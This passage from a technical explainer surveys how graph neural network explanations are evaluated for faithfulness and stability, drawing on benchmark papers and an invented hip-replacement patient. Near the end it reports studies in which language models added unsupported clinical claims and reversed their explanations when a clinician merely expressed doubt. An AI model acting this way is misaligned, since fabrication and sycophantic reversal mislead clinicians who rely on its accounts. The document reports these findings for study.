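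| True chemical group | 0.619 | 0.627 | −0.008 |
| Adversarial subgraph | 0.697 | −0.030 | 0.727 |

The model lost most of its confidence when given only the true group. It was slightly more confident with only the irrelevant subgraph than with the whole molecule, and all three scores were better for the irrelevant subgraph, which is the wrong explanation.

The "true" group is correct chemically, but the model may have relied on something else, since this kind of GNN classified only 81% of MUTAG test molecules correctly. Zheng and colleagues also tested artificial graphs in which the attached shape determines the label, and there the model was right 99% of the time. The standard scores again favoured the adversarial subgraph, but by small margins (a Fidelity+ of −0.010 against −0.012, for example). Together, the two cases are a good argument against trusting the scores without further checks,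 though the MUTAG result is less certain despite being more dramatic.

They also give a mathematical example in which the model certainly uses the right feature. Some of the large graphs in the example contain a ring that passes through every node, and the model predicts "yes" only if the ring is present and the graph has a normal number of edges. The ring is the perfect explanation, but it has too few edges on its own, so the model predicts "no" when given only the ring. As the graphs grow, the ring's score (Fidelity+ minus Fidelity−) approaches zero, while a large random set of edges scores above zero whenever more than half of the graphs contain the ring.

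### Removing a little at a time

Zheng and colleagues' solution is to delete much less. Their version of Fidelity+ removes a random 10% of the explanation's edges, and their version of Fidelity− keeps the whole explanation plus a random 90% of the other edges. In symbols, with $E_\alpha$ for a random selection of a share $\alpha$ of the edges,

$$\text{Fid}^{+}_{\alpha_1} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(G_S))\big], \qquad \text{Fid}^{-}_{\alpha_2} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f(G_S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus G_S))\big],$$

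where $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$. Each score is an average over 50 random draws. The altered graphs stay close to those in the training data, and the new scores rank both true explanations above the adversarial ones. For the MUTAG molecule, the new Fidelity+ is 0.092 for the true group and 0.056 for the irrelevant subgraph.

To test the scores more widely, the researchers took known explanations from four datasets and gradually made them worse by removing correct edges and adding wrong ones. A good Fidelity+ score should fall as errors increase, giving a rank correlation of −1. For one common type of GNN on MUTAG, the correlation was −0.19 with the standard Fidelity+ and −1.00 with the new version. The new scores were nearly perfect in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

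In the eighth dataset, every fidelity score, old and new, ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the model generalised poorly on that dataset, but it classified 97% of the test cases correctly. The model may have learned to use something other than the planted pattern. Whatever the cause, a hospital could not have spotted the problem from the model's accuracy.

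The new scores took roughly 4 to 17 times as long to compute, which is manageable. Their sensitivity to the settings is a bigger concern. On one dataset, the correlation had the wrong sign when more than 20% of the edges were deleted.

Partial removal also gives small explanations low scores, even when they are perfect. If each of the invented patient's three edges has a 10% chance of deletion, 73% of draws delete nothing. Partial removal can also miss redundant evidence, such as two pain drugs when either alone is enough for the prediction, because draws rarely delete both.

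### Retraining the model

Another solution is to let the model get used to incomplete graphs. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. An explainer ranks the edges of every graph by importance.
2. The evaluator deletes the top 10% from the training and test graphs.
3. The model trains a little further on the reduced training graphs, a step known as fine-tuning.
4. The evaluator measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs, then repeats the process for 20%, 30% and so on.

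The GInX score is one minus the accuracy, so it rises when the deleted edges carried information that the model cannot recover from the remaining edges. To check the procedure, the researchers deleted edges from artificial graphs in the worst possible order, starting with the irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell without fine-tuning but not with it, which confirms that deletion alone reduces accuracy.

They then tested explainers on six datasets. Deleting random edges did more harm than deleting the edges chosen by Grad-CAM, occlusion, PGExplainer, RCExplainer or integrated gradients (a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one). GNNExplainer did better, about as well as random choice and the known true explanations.

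This is weak evidence against the first group, because the test is a poor basis for ranking explainers. On all but one of the datasets with known explanations, random deletion did about as much harm as deleting the true explanation. Amara and colleagues suggest that the informative edges depend on each other, so losing any few of them spoils the pattern.

Fine-tuning also means that the procedure measures what information the edges hold for a model that can adapt, which is not quite faithfulness. If the invented patient's model loses the opioid edges and learns to use the anti-inflammatory instead, its accuracy stays high and the opioid looks unimportant, even though the original model may have used it. The procedure also requires a lot of computation, because every explainer needs its own fine-tuned model at every level of deletion. The researchers propose it for validating other metrics,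 not for routine use.

A subtler flaw of retraining, discussed in *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024), is that the pattern of deletions can reveal the answer. If an explainer removes the opioid edge from every high-risk patient, the retrained model can learn that a visit with nothing attached means high risk. Accuracy then stays high even though the opioid was important.

*F-Fidelity* fine-tunes a copy of the model once, on inputs with random parts missing, and uses that copy to judge every explainer. The evaluation never removes more of an input than was missing during fine-tuning. For example, if at most 10 of 100 elements were missing then, an explanation of 40 elements would lose no more than 10 of them. This avoids the leak and takes much less computation than retraining for each explainer. The method still requires training data and permission to alter a copy of the model,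 and the copy may not work exactly as the original does. The paper reports experiments on images, time series and text, so the method's value for patient graphs has yet to be shown.

### Testing explanations on different populations

The newest proposal is to judge an explanation by how well it helps a model handle unfamiliar data. In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) reason that the true cause of an outcome should predict it everywhere, unlike a coincidence in the training data. They divided each dataset into four parts by some property, such as molecular weight, then trained a model on one part and tested it on the others. A clinical equivalent would be to train on patients in their fifties and test on patients in their eighties.

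They trained one GNN normally and another with a penalty for being sensitive to nodes outside the explanation. The score is the percentage gain in accuracy on the unfamiliar parts:

$$\mathrm{EGS} = \frac{\text{accuracy with guidance} - \text{accuracy without}}{\text{accuracy without}} \times 100\%$$

The study used 11,200 trained models across four datasets, four GNN designs and eight explainers. In the main results, guidance from known true explanations always improved the model, by 0.01% to 10.6%. On MUTAG, guidance from most explainers also helped, but much less than guidance from the true explanation. Guidance from one gradient method made the model worse on two of the four splits.

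The positive scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because Zhang and colleagues report the best gain among the other three parts for each training part, and the best of three will often be above zero by chance. On one artificial dataset, many explainers scored exactly zero because the method reduces each explainer's output to its most common connected pattern, which was often a simple path of three nodes. That path occurs all over the graphs, so the method marked every node as important and the guidance had no effect.

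More fundamentally, this score measures whether an explanation finds the cause of the outcome. A faithful explanation of the model that relied on blood pressure reviews would therefore probably get a low score. The test might help a researcher who wants to learn about the disease, but a GP who wants to know why this model predicted 0.80 needs a different test.

### Randomising the weights

One easy check doesn't require deleting any part of the graph. The evaluator replaces the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, with random numbers and runs the explainer again. The randomized model contains no information about the disease, so if the highlighted subgraph hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the original model learned.

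Adebayo and colleagues made this test well known in 2018 with image models. Some popular methods produced almost the same picture before and after the weights were randomized, because they were mostly tracing the edges of objects in the image. Something similar could happen on a patient graph, where a visit with many attached items receives many messages whatever the weights are. An explainer might therefore highlight that visit even in an untrained model.

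The evaluator can randomise all the layers at once or work backwards from the last one, comparing the ranking of edges at each stage. Because a small graph has few possible rankings, it makes sense to repeat the test with several sets of random weights and many patients. Hancox and colleagues applied this kind of test to their hip-replacement model.

If an explainer's output doesn't depend on the model's weights, that is strong evidence against the explainer. Passing this test proves little, because an explanation can depend on the weights and still point to the wrong part of the record.

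### Planting a known shortcut

A more demanding check is to give the model a reason that the evaluator already knows. Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) built such a test into *BAGEL*, a benchmark for graph explainers. They used networks of scientific papers, in which a GNN predicts each paper's topic from its text and its links to other papers. The test has four steps:

1. Find papers that the model classifies wrongly.
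2. Link each of them to ten training papers on its correct topic. These extra links are the decoys.
3. Retrain the model and keep only the papers that it now classifies correctly.
4. Run the explainer on these papers and count how many decoys it finds.

The third step makes the test useful. In an ordinary artificial dataset, the evaluator plants a pattern and hopes that the model learned it. Here, a change from a wrong answer to a right one is evidence that the model used the decoys. With one common GNN, the answer changed this way for 79 of 88 misclassified papers.

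When each explainer could return 20 nodes for that model, GNNExplainer found 84% of the decoys, a simple gradient method found 46% and PGM-Explainer found 22%. GNNExplainer also ranked first or tied for first on the other three GNN designs, although one of those results is based on only six papers.

A hospital could run a similar test by adding a meaningless administrative code to the records of most training patients who later had a hip replacement, retraining the model, and looking for patients whose predicted risk rises when they have the code. An explainer that fails to highlight the code for these patients would probably miss a real shortcut too. An explainer that does highlight it might still miss real shortcuts, because most are much harder to detect than ten extra links or a code that almost perfectly predicts the outcome. The test also needs a specially trained model, so it assesses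 the explainer but not the explanations of the model in use.

### What the benchmarks found for post hoc explainers

The main comparisons date from 2021 to 2023. They mostly used graphs of citations, molecules, loan records and artificial shapes, and none used patient graphs.

The 2021 study by Agarwal and colleagues combined theory with experiments. The theory sets a ceiling on unfaithfulness:

$$\text{unfaithfulness} \;\le\; \gamma\,\frac{1+|K|}{|K|}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

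Here $K$ is the set containing the case and its altered copies, $\Delta$ is the change in the node's vector when the model uses only the explanation, and $\gamma$ depends on the size of the model's weights. An explanation is therefore safest when the model is not very sensitive and the omitted parts barely affect the node. The ceiling limits how bad an explanation can be, but it doesn't guarantee that any explainer is good. The measured values stayed below it.

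The experiments compared seven explainers with two random baselines on nine datasets. On most of the datasets, a random set of edges had the lowest unfaithfulness. On a graph of credit card customers, only GraphMASK scored lower than random edges, with 0.012 against 0.020. GNNExplainer scored 0.021, PGExplainer 0.028 and integrated gradients 0.147.

Part of this result probably comes from the design. An edge explanation leaves all the customer's own features in place, while a feature explanation blanks out most of them. If the model relies mainly on the customer's own features, any selection of edges will appear faithful. The same could happen with a patient graph that has detailed laboratory results at each visit.

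Rathee and colleagues avoided some of the problems with deletion by keeping the features in the explanation, replacing the others with values drawn from the data, and counting how often the prediction stayed the same. On one citation network, an explainer called Zorro scored 0.97, GNNExplainer scored 0.71, and simple gradients scored 0.15, the same as an empty explanation. Zorro's score warrants some caution because the same paper introduced both Zorro and the measure, and the same four people wrote *BAGEL*.

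The ranking reversed on a different task. The researchers turned film reviews into graphs of words and used a GNN to predict whether each review was positive. Keeping only the words chosen by GNNExplainer lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.56, and removing them changed it by −0.01. Simple gradients, which had tied with an empty explanation on the earlier task, did far better, with corresponding changes of 0.02 and 0.39. Rathee and colleagues suggest that GNNExplainer did poorly because it learns its masks for nodes and features together, while this test used only the nodes.

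Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced GraphXAI, a software library that includes a generator for artificial graphs with known explanations. They tested eight explainers, and the table shows unfaithfulness scores for some of them, where lower scores mean more faithful explanations.

| Method | Artificial graph, node explanations | Artificial graph, edge explanations | Benzene molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
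| Random | 0.579 | 0.419 | 0.513 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.302 | 0.444 |
| PGExplainer | 0.557 | 0.171 | 0.375 |
| SubgraphX | 0.254 | 0.548 | 0.513 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.545 | not applicable | 0.182 |

In the artificial graph, SubgraphX was by far the best method at choosing nodes but worse than random at choosing edges. On the benzene molecules it only matched the random baseline. So neither SubgraphX nor any other method in the table can be called faithful in general. All of them also did worse on larger explanations. Average unfaithfulness rose to 0.75 when the true explanation was a five-node "house" instead of a triangle, which is discouraging for patients with long, complicated histories.

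In the benzene results, integrated gradients had the lowest unfaithfulness, but its explanations overlapped less with the known chemical pattern than random ones did (0.044 against 0.108, where 1 is a perfect match). SubgraphX had the best overlap, 0.371, but was no more faithful than random. Perhaps the model recognised benzene from something other than the known pattern, and integrated gradients found it. Or perhaps deletion distorted the score, as it did in the adversarial case. The published numbers are not enough to tell which, but planting a shortcut in the same molecules would be one way to find out.

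### Do self-explainable models do better?

Self-explainable models are supposed to avoid these problems because the explanation is part of how they make the prediction. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* by comparing each model's own explanation with random subgraphs of the same size, on two sets of molecules and two sets of artificial graphs.

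One of the models, GISST, learns importance scores for edges and features, with a penalty that keeps the explanation small. The others, ProtGNN and two variants of PIGNN, compare the graph with prototypes, which are stored patterns typical of each class. Their explanation is the part of the graph that best matches a prototype.

The results varied widely, even for one model. When classifying molecules by whether they can enter the brain, a PIGNN variant had an unfaithfulness of 0.07, against 0.16 for random subgraphs. On artificial graphs, the same variant classified every test graph correctly, but its unfaithfulness was 0.50, against 0.42 for random subgraphs. Removing its explanation changed whether the answer was right in only 1% of cases, compared with 50% for a random subgraph, so the explanation had not identified what the model used to classify these graphs.

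A good score could be just as misleading. ProtGNN had a perfect unfaithfulness score of 0.00 on MUTAG, but random subgraphs also scored 0.00, because the predicted probabilities hardly changed whatever the input.

Christiansen and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the prototype models' failures. The prediction follows from the match with the prototypes, so an explanation in terms of prototypes is faithful. But to show that explanation to a person, the software has to translate the match back into nodes and edges, and the translation is inexact. Some of the differences are within the variation between runs. The study was preliminary, with four models and five runs each, but it still refutes the idea that such models are faithful by design.

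Models that pass a selected subgraph to a separate predictor don't need this translation, but they can fail in another way. The selector described earlier learned to keep the statin edge for every high-risk patient as a signal to the predictor. If an evaluator gives the predictor only that edge, the prediction is again 0.80, so Fidelity− is zero and the explanation looks perfect. If the evaluator deletes the edge from the record and runs the whole model, the selector may use the hypertension edge as the signal instead, leaving the prediction at 0.80.

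A large disagreement between the two scores is therefore a warning sign. A more direct test is to add a statin to the record of a low-risk patient and run the whole model. If the statin drove the prediction, the predicted risk should rise. If it was only a signal, the selector should not select it for this patient, and the predicted risk should stay low.

### When the order of events matters

In a patient graph, the edge from one visit to the next has a direction, unlike a chemical bond in a molecule. Both benchmark studies by Agarwal and colleagues define their graphs as undirected, so their results provide little evidence about whether an explainer can recover the order of events.

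Ignoring direction can lose information at two points. The first is the model. Anyone can turn a directed graph $G$ into its undirected version $U(G)$ by dropping the arrowheads, but not the reverse, so the undirected version can never tell the model more about the outcome $Y$:

$$I(Y; U(G)) \le I(Y; G)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information. One patient might take the anti-inflammatory first and the opioid two visits later, while another takes them in the opposite order. If the visits have no dates or ages and the edges have no direction, the two patients' graphs are identical, so the model must give both the same risk even if only one has worsening pain. In the invented patient's graph, the age stored at each visit preserves the order, so the loss would be smaller.

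The explainer can also lose a link's direction when the model has kept it. Many GNNs pass messages forwards and backwards in time along the same link, with different weights. If the forward message has an importance of 0.9 and the backward one 0.1, an explainer that assigns one score to the link might report 0.5. The GP would see a moderately important connection between two visits but not learn that the model was using the earlier visit to interpret the later one.

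Deleting the whole link cannot reveal this, because it removes both messages at once. An evaluator can instead delete the messages one at a time, or reverse the order of two visits, and see whether the prediction changes. Reversing visits can also create an out-of-distribution input, such as a patient who has a follow-up appointment before the operation. Swapping events that occur in either order, such as starting a statin and starting a painkiller, would be safer.

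## Would the explanation be the same the next time?

Suppose the GP opens the invented patient's record on Monday and the screen highlights the opioid. On Friday the predicted risk is still 0.80, but the screen highlights the anti-inflammatory instead. Four kinds of change could cause this, and not all of them are faults.

| What changed between Monday and Friday | Should the explanation stay the same? |
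|---|---|
| Nothing, except that the software ran the explainer again | Yes |
| Someone made a trivial correction to the record | Yes, if the model responds to the corrected record in the same way |
| The developers retrained the model, and the new one is equally accurate | Not necessarily, because it may use different information |
| The hospital switched to another explainer | Not necessarily, because it may define importance differently |

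If the software explains the same prediction twice, any difference between the explanations comes from random steps in the explainer, such as GNNExplainer's starting mask. The patient and the model have not changed, so the GP should get the same explanation both times.

A trivial correction, such as moving the second visit by a day, should normally also leave the explanation unchanged. But some explanations can change for a good reason. The invented patient's counterfactual explanation was the osteoarthritis, because removing it lowers the risk to 0.45, below the flag threshold of 0.50. If a corrected date of birth raised every prediction in the earlier table by 0.06, removing the osteoarthritis would leave a risk of 0.51, still above the threshold. The smallest deletion that removes the flag would then be any two of the three pain items. Both explanations are correct, although the prediction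 changed by only 0.06.

Retraining is different because two equally accurate models can use different information. Suppose nearly all patients in the training data who took an opioid for joint pain had also taken an anti-inflammatory. The model from one training run might rely on the opioid, and the model from another might rely on the anti-inflammatory. They would predict the same risk for almost every patient, but a faithful explainer would highlight a different drug for each model. An explainer that highlighted the opioid both times would be more stable, but wrong about one of the models.

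### Measuring the agreement between two explanations

The usual measure for two sets of edges, $A$ and $B$, is the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of edges in both sets by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A patient with a longer history might have a graph with 20 edges. If two runs each select four edges and have two in common, six edges appear in at least one explanation, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33.

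Two random picks of four edges from 20 share 4 × 4/20 = 0.8 edges on average. This corresponds to an overlap of 0.8/7.2, or 0.11, close to the exact average of 0.12 over all possible picks. About 16% of random pairs share at least two edges, which gives an overlap of 0.33 or more, so a single pair of runs with an overlap of 0.33 is weak evidence that the explainer's results are repeatable.

*Alternative Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a study of how people choose between means of transport, shows how to correct for chance. The researchers trained their model 20 times, computed the average overlap $J$ between the graphs it learned, and simulated random graphs 500,000 times to find the overlap expected by chance, $J_0$. The corrected score is $(J - J_0)/(1 - J_0)$, which is 0 at the chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Their model scored 0.127, which is clearly above chance but low, while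 the 20-edge example scores 0.24.

Rank correlation compares the whole order of importance instead of the top few items. Suppose one run ranks the invented patient's five items as opioid, osteoarthritis, anti-inflammatory, hypertension, statin. If a second run swaps the last two, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.9, and it is also 0.9 if the run instead swaps the osteoarthritis and the anti-inflammatory. But on a screen that shows only the top two items, the GP would see no difference after the first swap, while the second would replace the osteoarthritis with the anti-inflammatory and reduce the Jaccard overlap to 0.33.

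Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, use the scores themselves. Their procedure for edges works as follows:

1. Run the explainer twice on the same case with the same model, to get two lists of edge scores.
2. Keep the edges that can affect the prediction, and rescale each list so that its squared scores add up to 1. Call the results $\hat s_1$ and $\hat s_2$.
3. Compute the similarity of the pair, $1 - \lVert \hat s_1 - \hat s_2 \rVert_2 / 2$.
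4. Repeat with new pairs and average the results. After 30 pairs, start checking whether the average has settled, and stop at 100 pairs at the latest.

Nerini and colleagues recommend a score of at least 0.95 for regulatory reports, accept 0.80 to 0.95 for internal diagnostics, and advise developers to investigate anything lower. These thresholds are less strict than they look. The formula gives 0 only when the two lists are exact opposites, although they describe that score as completely random. Mask values are never negative, so even two masks with no edge in common score 0.29. In the 20-edge example, the score is 0.50 if each run gives its four edges equal weight.

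A reader also has to check what a paper means by "stability". *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) uses the word to mean that fidelity stays about the same as the explanation gets larger or smaller. An explainer could meet this definition while selecting different edges on every run.

### Running the same explainer again

Nerini and colleagues tested eight explainers on networks of scientific papers, software developers and film ratings, and on artificial graphs. None of the data were clinical. Six of the explainers work backwards through the model without a random step, so they scored exactly 1.00 for repeatability. GNNExplainer scored between 0.96 and 0.99. GraphMASK's edge scores were less repeatable, averaging 0.80 to 0.89.

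GNNExplainer's result does not establish that its edge rankings are stable, because the measure can stay high when the ranking changes. If every mask value lies between 0.5 and 0.6, two runs with unrelated values still score about 0.96, although their top four edges overlap only by chance. The averages do not show whether GNNExplainer's mask values fell in such a narrow range. A hospital that displays only the top edges should therefore measure how much those edges overlap between runs.

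A perfect stability score can also come from an arbitrary rule. Suppose a patient has two identical opioid prescriptions at one visit, and the explanation has room for only one. If the software always picks the one stored first, the explanation never changes, even though the choice is meaningless. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) measured this effect for interchangeable parts of a graph. Breaking ties by storage order gave an overlap of 1.00 between runs, and breaking them at random gave 0.80. Showing all the interchangeable parts also gave 1.00, without an arbitrary choice. Such ties accounted for only 0.4% of the pairs of GNNExplainer runs that returned different subgraphs.

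### Altering the record

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, built a system that predicts death in hospital for intensive care patients with acute heart failure. Its prediction models use a table of 18 clinical features and features derived from the SNOMED CT hierarchy, and are not GNNs. When the researchers added noise to the inputs, the top SHAP features had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.75 with the original ones. In a list of ten features, that would mean one or two were replaced. Some of these replacements may be correct, because the noise could also have changed how the model reached its prediction.

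Self-explainable GNNs allow a stricter test, in which the model receives its own explanation as input. If the highlighted edges are the basis of the prediction, the model should highlight them again. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied four such models on molecules and artificial graphs. The second explanation often differed from the first, dropping some edges and adding others. Most changes affected edges outside the known explanation, while edges within it usually kept their scores.

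The direct cause of the change in scores is message passing. These models score an edge from the vectors of the two nodes it connects, and those vectors depend on the surrounding edges. Feeding the explanation back changes the weights of the surrounding edges, which changes the vectors. Only some scores change, and Tai and colleagues propose that this is because the model learns a definite high or low signal for some edges, while the scores of others depend mostly on their surroundings.

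Experiments with the size penalty fit this idea. On one artificial dataset, a model with a weak penalty was about 95% to 97% accurate, and the scores of important edges were largely stable. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell to 81%, and these scores varied with the edges' surroundings. Forcing explanations to be very short can therefore make both the prediction and the explanation worse.

Tai and colleagues use the instability to correct the explanation. If an edge scores $m_1$ on the first pass and $m_2$ on the second, its corrected score is

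$$\tilde m = \max\bigl(0,\; (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\,m_1\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the statin edge scores 0.8 and then 0.3, while the opioid edge scores 0.7 both times. With $\eta = 1$, the statin drops to 0.4 and the opioid stays at 0.7, so the opioid now ranks first.

The correction improved the match with the known explanation in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gains were about four percentage points, on benzene molecules. Its effect on Fidelity− was mixed, with two of the four models doing worse on one set of molecules, so a better match with the known explanation did not always mean a more faithful explanation.

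The extra pass adds only 4% to 6% to the computation, while an older method, which compares explanations from five separately trained models, adds about 400%. Using both methods worked better than using the older one alone. But if the separately trained models have learned to use different drugs, their combined explanation may not describe the model that made the patient's prediction.

### Retraining the model

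In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) chose a problem so simple that every model solved it perfectly. The models had to distinguish two kinds of random graph with 300 nodes each. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, links join nodes at random, so most nodes have a similar number of links. In a Barabási–Albert graph, new nodes are more likely to link to well-connected ones, which produces a few large hubs.

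Each node had four features: its degree (number of links), the average degree of its neighbours, how densely its neighbours link to each other, and its core number, which measures how deeply it sits within a well-connected part of the graph. The researchers trained three GNN designs with one to four layers and used GNNExplainer to rate the features. They expected degree to matter most because it is the textbook difference between the two kinds of graph.

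Every model was 100% accurate, but the importance of the features depended on the model's design, the number of layers, the size of the node vectors and the random seed. Degree was often no more important than neighbour degree or core number, and was sometimes less important. Only the density of links among neighbours was consistently unimportant, as expected. Feature importance also varied in a harder task based on four real networks, including the US airport network and human protein interactions, although the models were again perfectly accurate.

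Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov find the effect of the seed especially alarming. They acknowledge two possible causes: the retrained model may use different features, or GNNExplainer may have settled on a different mask. The experiment can't separate these, but researchers could do so by training, say, five models and running the explainer ten times on each. If explanations of the same model agree closely but those of different models do not, the models probably use different features. If explanations vary as much within one model as between models, the explainer is the more likely cause.

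The mismatch with theory is weaker evidence against GNNExplainer than the variation is. In a Barabási–Albert graph built in the usual way with three links per new node, almost every node has a core number of 3, whereas core numbers vary in a comparable Erdős–Rényi graph. A model could therefore solve the task from core number alone, and an explanation that identified only core number as important would then be correct.

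The effect of retraining also varies greatly between settings. *GRAFT* (2026) presents a method for finding the features that matter most to a GNN as a whole and compares its results across networks trained from different random starts. The overlap between these results ranged from 0.11 for one combination of dataset and GNN design to 1.00 for another. Developers who want to know how much a clinical model's explanations will change at the next update have to measure it on that model.

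### A ranking that depends on the explainer

The most detailed medical evidence on the effect of changing the explainer comes from images, not graphs. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three standard image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity.

The networks had already learned from everyday photographs. For the first ten passes through the X-rays, or epochs, the researchers kept those layers fixed. For the next ten, they allowed layers to adjust, which is known as fine-tuning. They then compared each network's heat maps at epoch 8 with its heat maps at epoch 19. By then, all three networks had an AUC above 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random case with a condition than to one without it.)

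To exclude changes caused by corrected mistakes, the study used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs. It counted a pixel as highlighted if its score exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, then calculated the Jaccard overlap between the early and late maps. It gave rare conditions extra weight so that common ones would not dominate the average.

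The maps were made with two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each position in the image by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ weights whole layers of detected features using a more complicated gradient calculation.

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 was the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 was the most stable with Grad-CAM++. The top two networks swapped places between methods, but ResNet50V2 came last with both. The two methods differed most for COVID-19, where InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

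The ranking also depends on the measure. Elangovan and Ting also report the correlation between the early and late maps, and by that measure ResNet50V2 is the most stable network with both explainers (0.403 and 0.506). A manufacturer could therefore make any of the three networks rank first for stability by choosing the explainer and the measure.

None of these figures shows that a heat map is wrong. Fine-tuning raised the networks' AUC from about 0.97 to above 0.99, so the networks changed, and a faithful map should reflect that. Elangovan and Ting conclude more narrowly, and with good support, that calling a model's explanations stable means little without naming the explanation method. They want research papers to test at least two methods, and regulators to require a new validation when a manufacturer changes the method in a device.

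Elangovan and Ting consider the objection that explainers ought to disagree because they measure different things. They partly accept it, but reply that this is why one method can't support a general claim. The problem extends well beyond medical images. They cite a 2024 study by Krishna and colleagues, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, in which 84% of practitioners reported conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Common methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients often contradicted each other, and practitioners had no agreed way to choose between them, so they relied on rules of thumb.

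### Explanations written by language models

Some systems use a language model to turn an explainer's scores into text, which adds another step that can vary. In NEURON, the language model writes an account of the patient's risk from the SHAP scores, the patient's notes, related SNOMED CT terms and a list of clinical thresholds.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues generated each explanation 30 times. The text had a stability of 1.000, compared with 0.971 for the SHAP scores, but the two figures measure different things. The researchers recomputed the SHAP scores every time, whereas they tested the text with the SHAP scores and evidence fixed, and recorded only which clinical factors each version mentioned. The perfect score therefore means that the language model mentioned the same factors each time it received the same scores and evidence. Two versions could describe a factor's effect differently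 and still count as identical.

This measure leaves out much about the text's accuracy. On average, the text gave the correct name, value and direction of effect for only 72% of the required items. Part of the shortfall may come from checking the text against recomputed SHAP scores instead of the ones the language model had received. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also report that the language model added information that its inputs did not support, despite explicit instructions not to.

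A written explanation can also change when a clinician questions it. *A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation* asked language models to explain a predicted risk of death in hospital and state whether they agreed with it, then expressed doubt about their answers. The predictions used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often reversed their position, while models with added reasoning abilities did so less often, though their stability was still limited.

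An explanation should not reverse when a challenge contains no new clinical information. If a system reverses its explanation when a GP asks "Are you sure?", it could drop a correct explanation as easily as an incorrect one, and the GP might mistake the reversal for a second opinion. The explanation should change, however, if the GP points out that the record contains someone else's blood test.

### Perfectly stable and still uninformative

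An explainer that always highlights the latest visit is perfectly stable without using the model. Similarly, one comparison method in *GRAFT* selects features by their frequency in the data, so its overlap between retrained networks is always 1.00.

Methods that do use the model can also be stable but rank features poorly. Nerini and colleagues also measured how often deleting or replacing the top-ranked parts of the input first changed the output faster than doing so in random order. A score of 0.50 is expected by chance. On tasks that classified edges, simple gradients had a perfect stability score of 1.00 but scored only 0.51 for their ranking of features. Multiplying the gradient by the input was just as stable and scored 0.87. The test counts ties as failures, so 0.51 may be somewhat too low, but the stability scores don't reflect the difference between the two methods.

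A language model's confidence can also be stable without being informative. In *LLM Doesn’t Know What It Doesn’t Know*, a model that made predictions from clinical tables reported a confidence between 0.856 and 0.937 whether its accuracy was 49% or 75.3%. Such a steady, high number would give a clinician almost no help in deciding when to rely on a prediction.

### Does agreement between two explainers show that they are right?

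Some clinical papers treat agreement between explainers as evidence about the model. Akal (2025), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks in Intensive Care Unit Mortality Prediction*, linked intensive care patients who shared a diagnosis category and trained a GNN to predict death in hospital. GNNExplainer and SubgraphX gave consistent explanations, and Akal concludes from this that the model relies on stable, clinically relevant relational patterns.

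Agreement between two explainers applied to one trained model can't show whether a retrained model would use the same pattern. It also can't establish clinical relevance, which needs separate evidence because neither explainer contains medical knowledge. Agreement might support faithfulness, but how strongly depends on how often two unfaithful explanations would also agree.

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that both explanations are faithful, and expects faithful explanations to agree 90% of the time. If unfaithful explanations agreed only 12% of the time, seeing the two agree would raise the developer's estimate to 88%. If unfaithful explanations agreed 60% of the time, the estimate would rise only to 60%.

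Explanations may well agree often even when they are unfaithful. GNNExplainer and SubgraphX both weaken or blank out parts of the graph and observe how the prediction changes, so the same out-of-distribution inputs can mislead both. When a patient has only three neighbours, there are also few ways for the explanations to differ. Some explainers are mathematically related, as He, Mishne and colleagues showed for GNNExplainer and gradients. The same concern applies when researchers combine several explainers into a consensus ranking of cancer genes.

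Disagreement, for its part, does not prove that either explainer is wrong, as the differing but correct results for the invented patient showed.

The test with randomised weights can show how much of the agreement between the two explainers comes from the graph alone. If they agree just as often on the randomised model, their agreement on the trained model is little evidence of what the trained model learned.

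## What does agreement with clinical knowledge prove?

An explanation's agreement with medical knowledge shows only that the explanation is plausible, although papers on clinical models often present it as evidence that the model works as it should. The invented patient's pain history, for example, was plausible even when the model had not used it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) also describes software that learns from human-written explanations to produce similar text for a model's predictions. Nothing ensures that this text describes how the model reached those predictions.

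| Explanation | What has happened | What a clinician should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and plausible | The model used information that clinicians also consider relevant | The prediction has a recognisable basis, though it may still be wrong |
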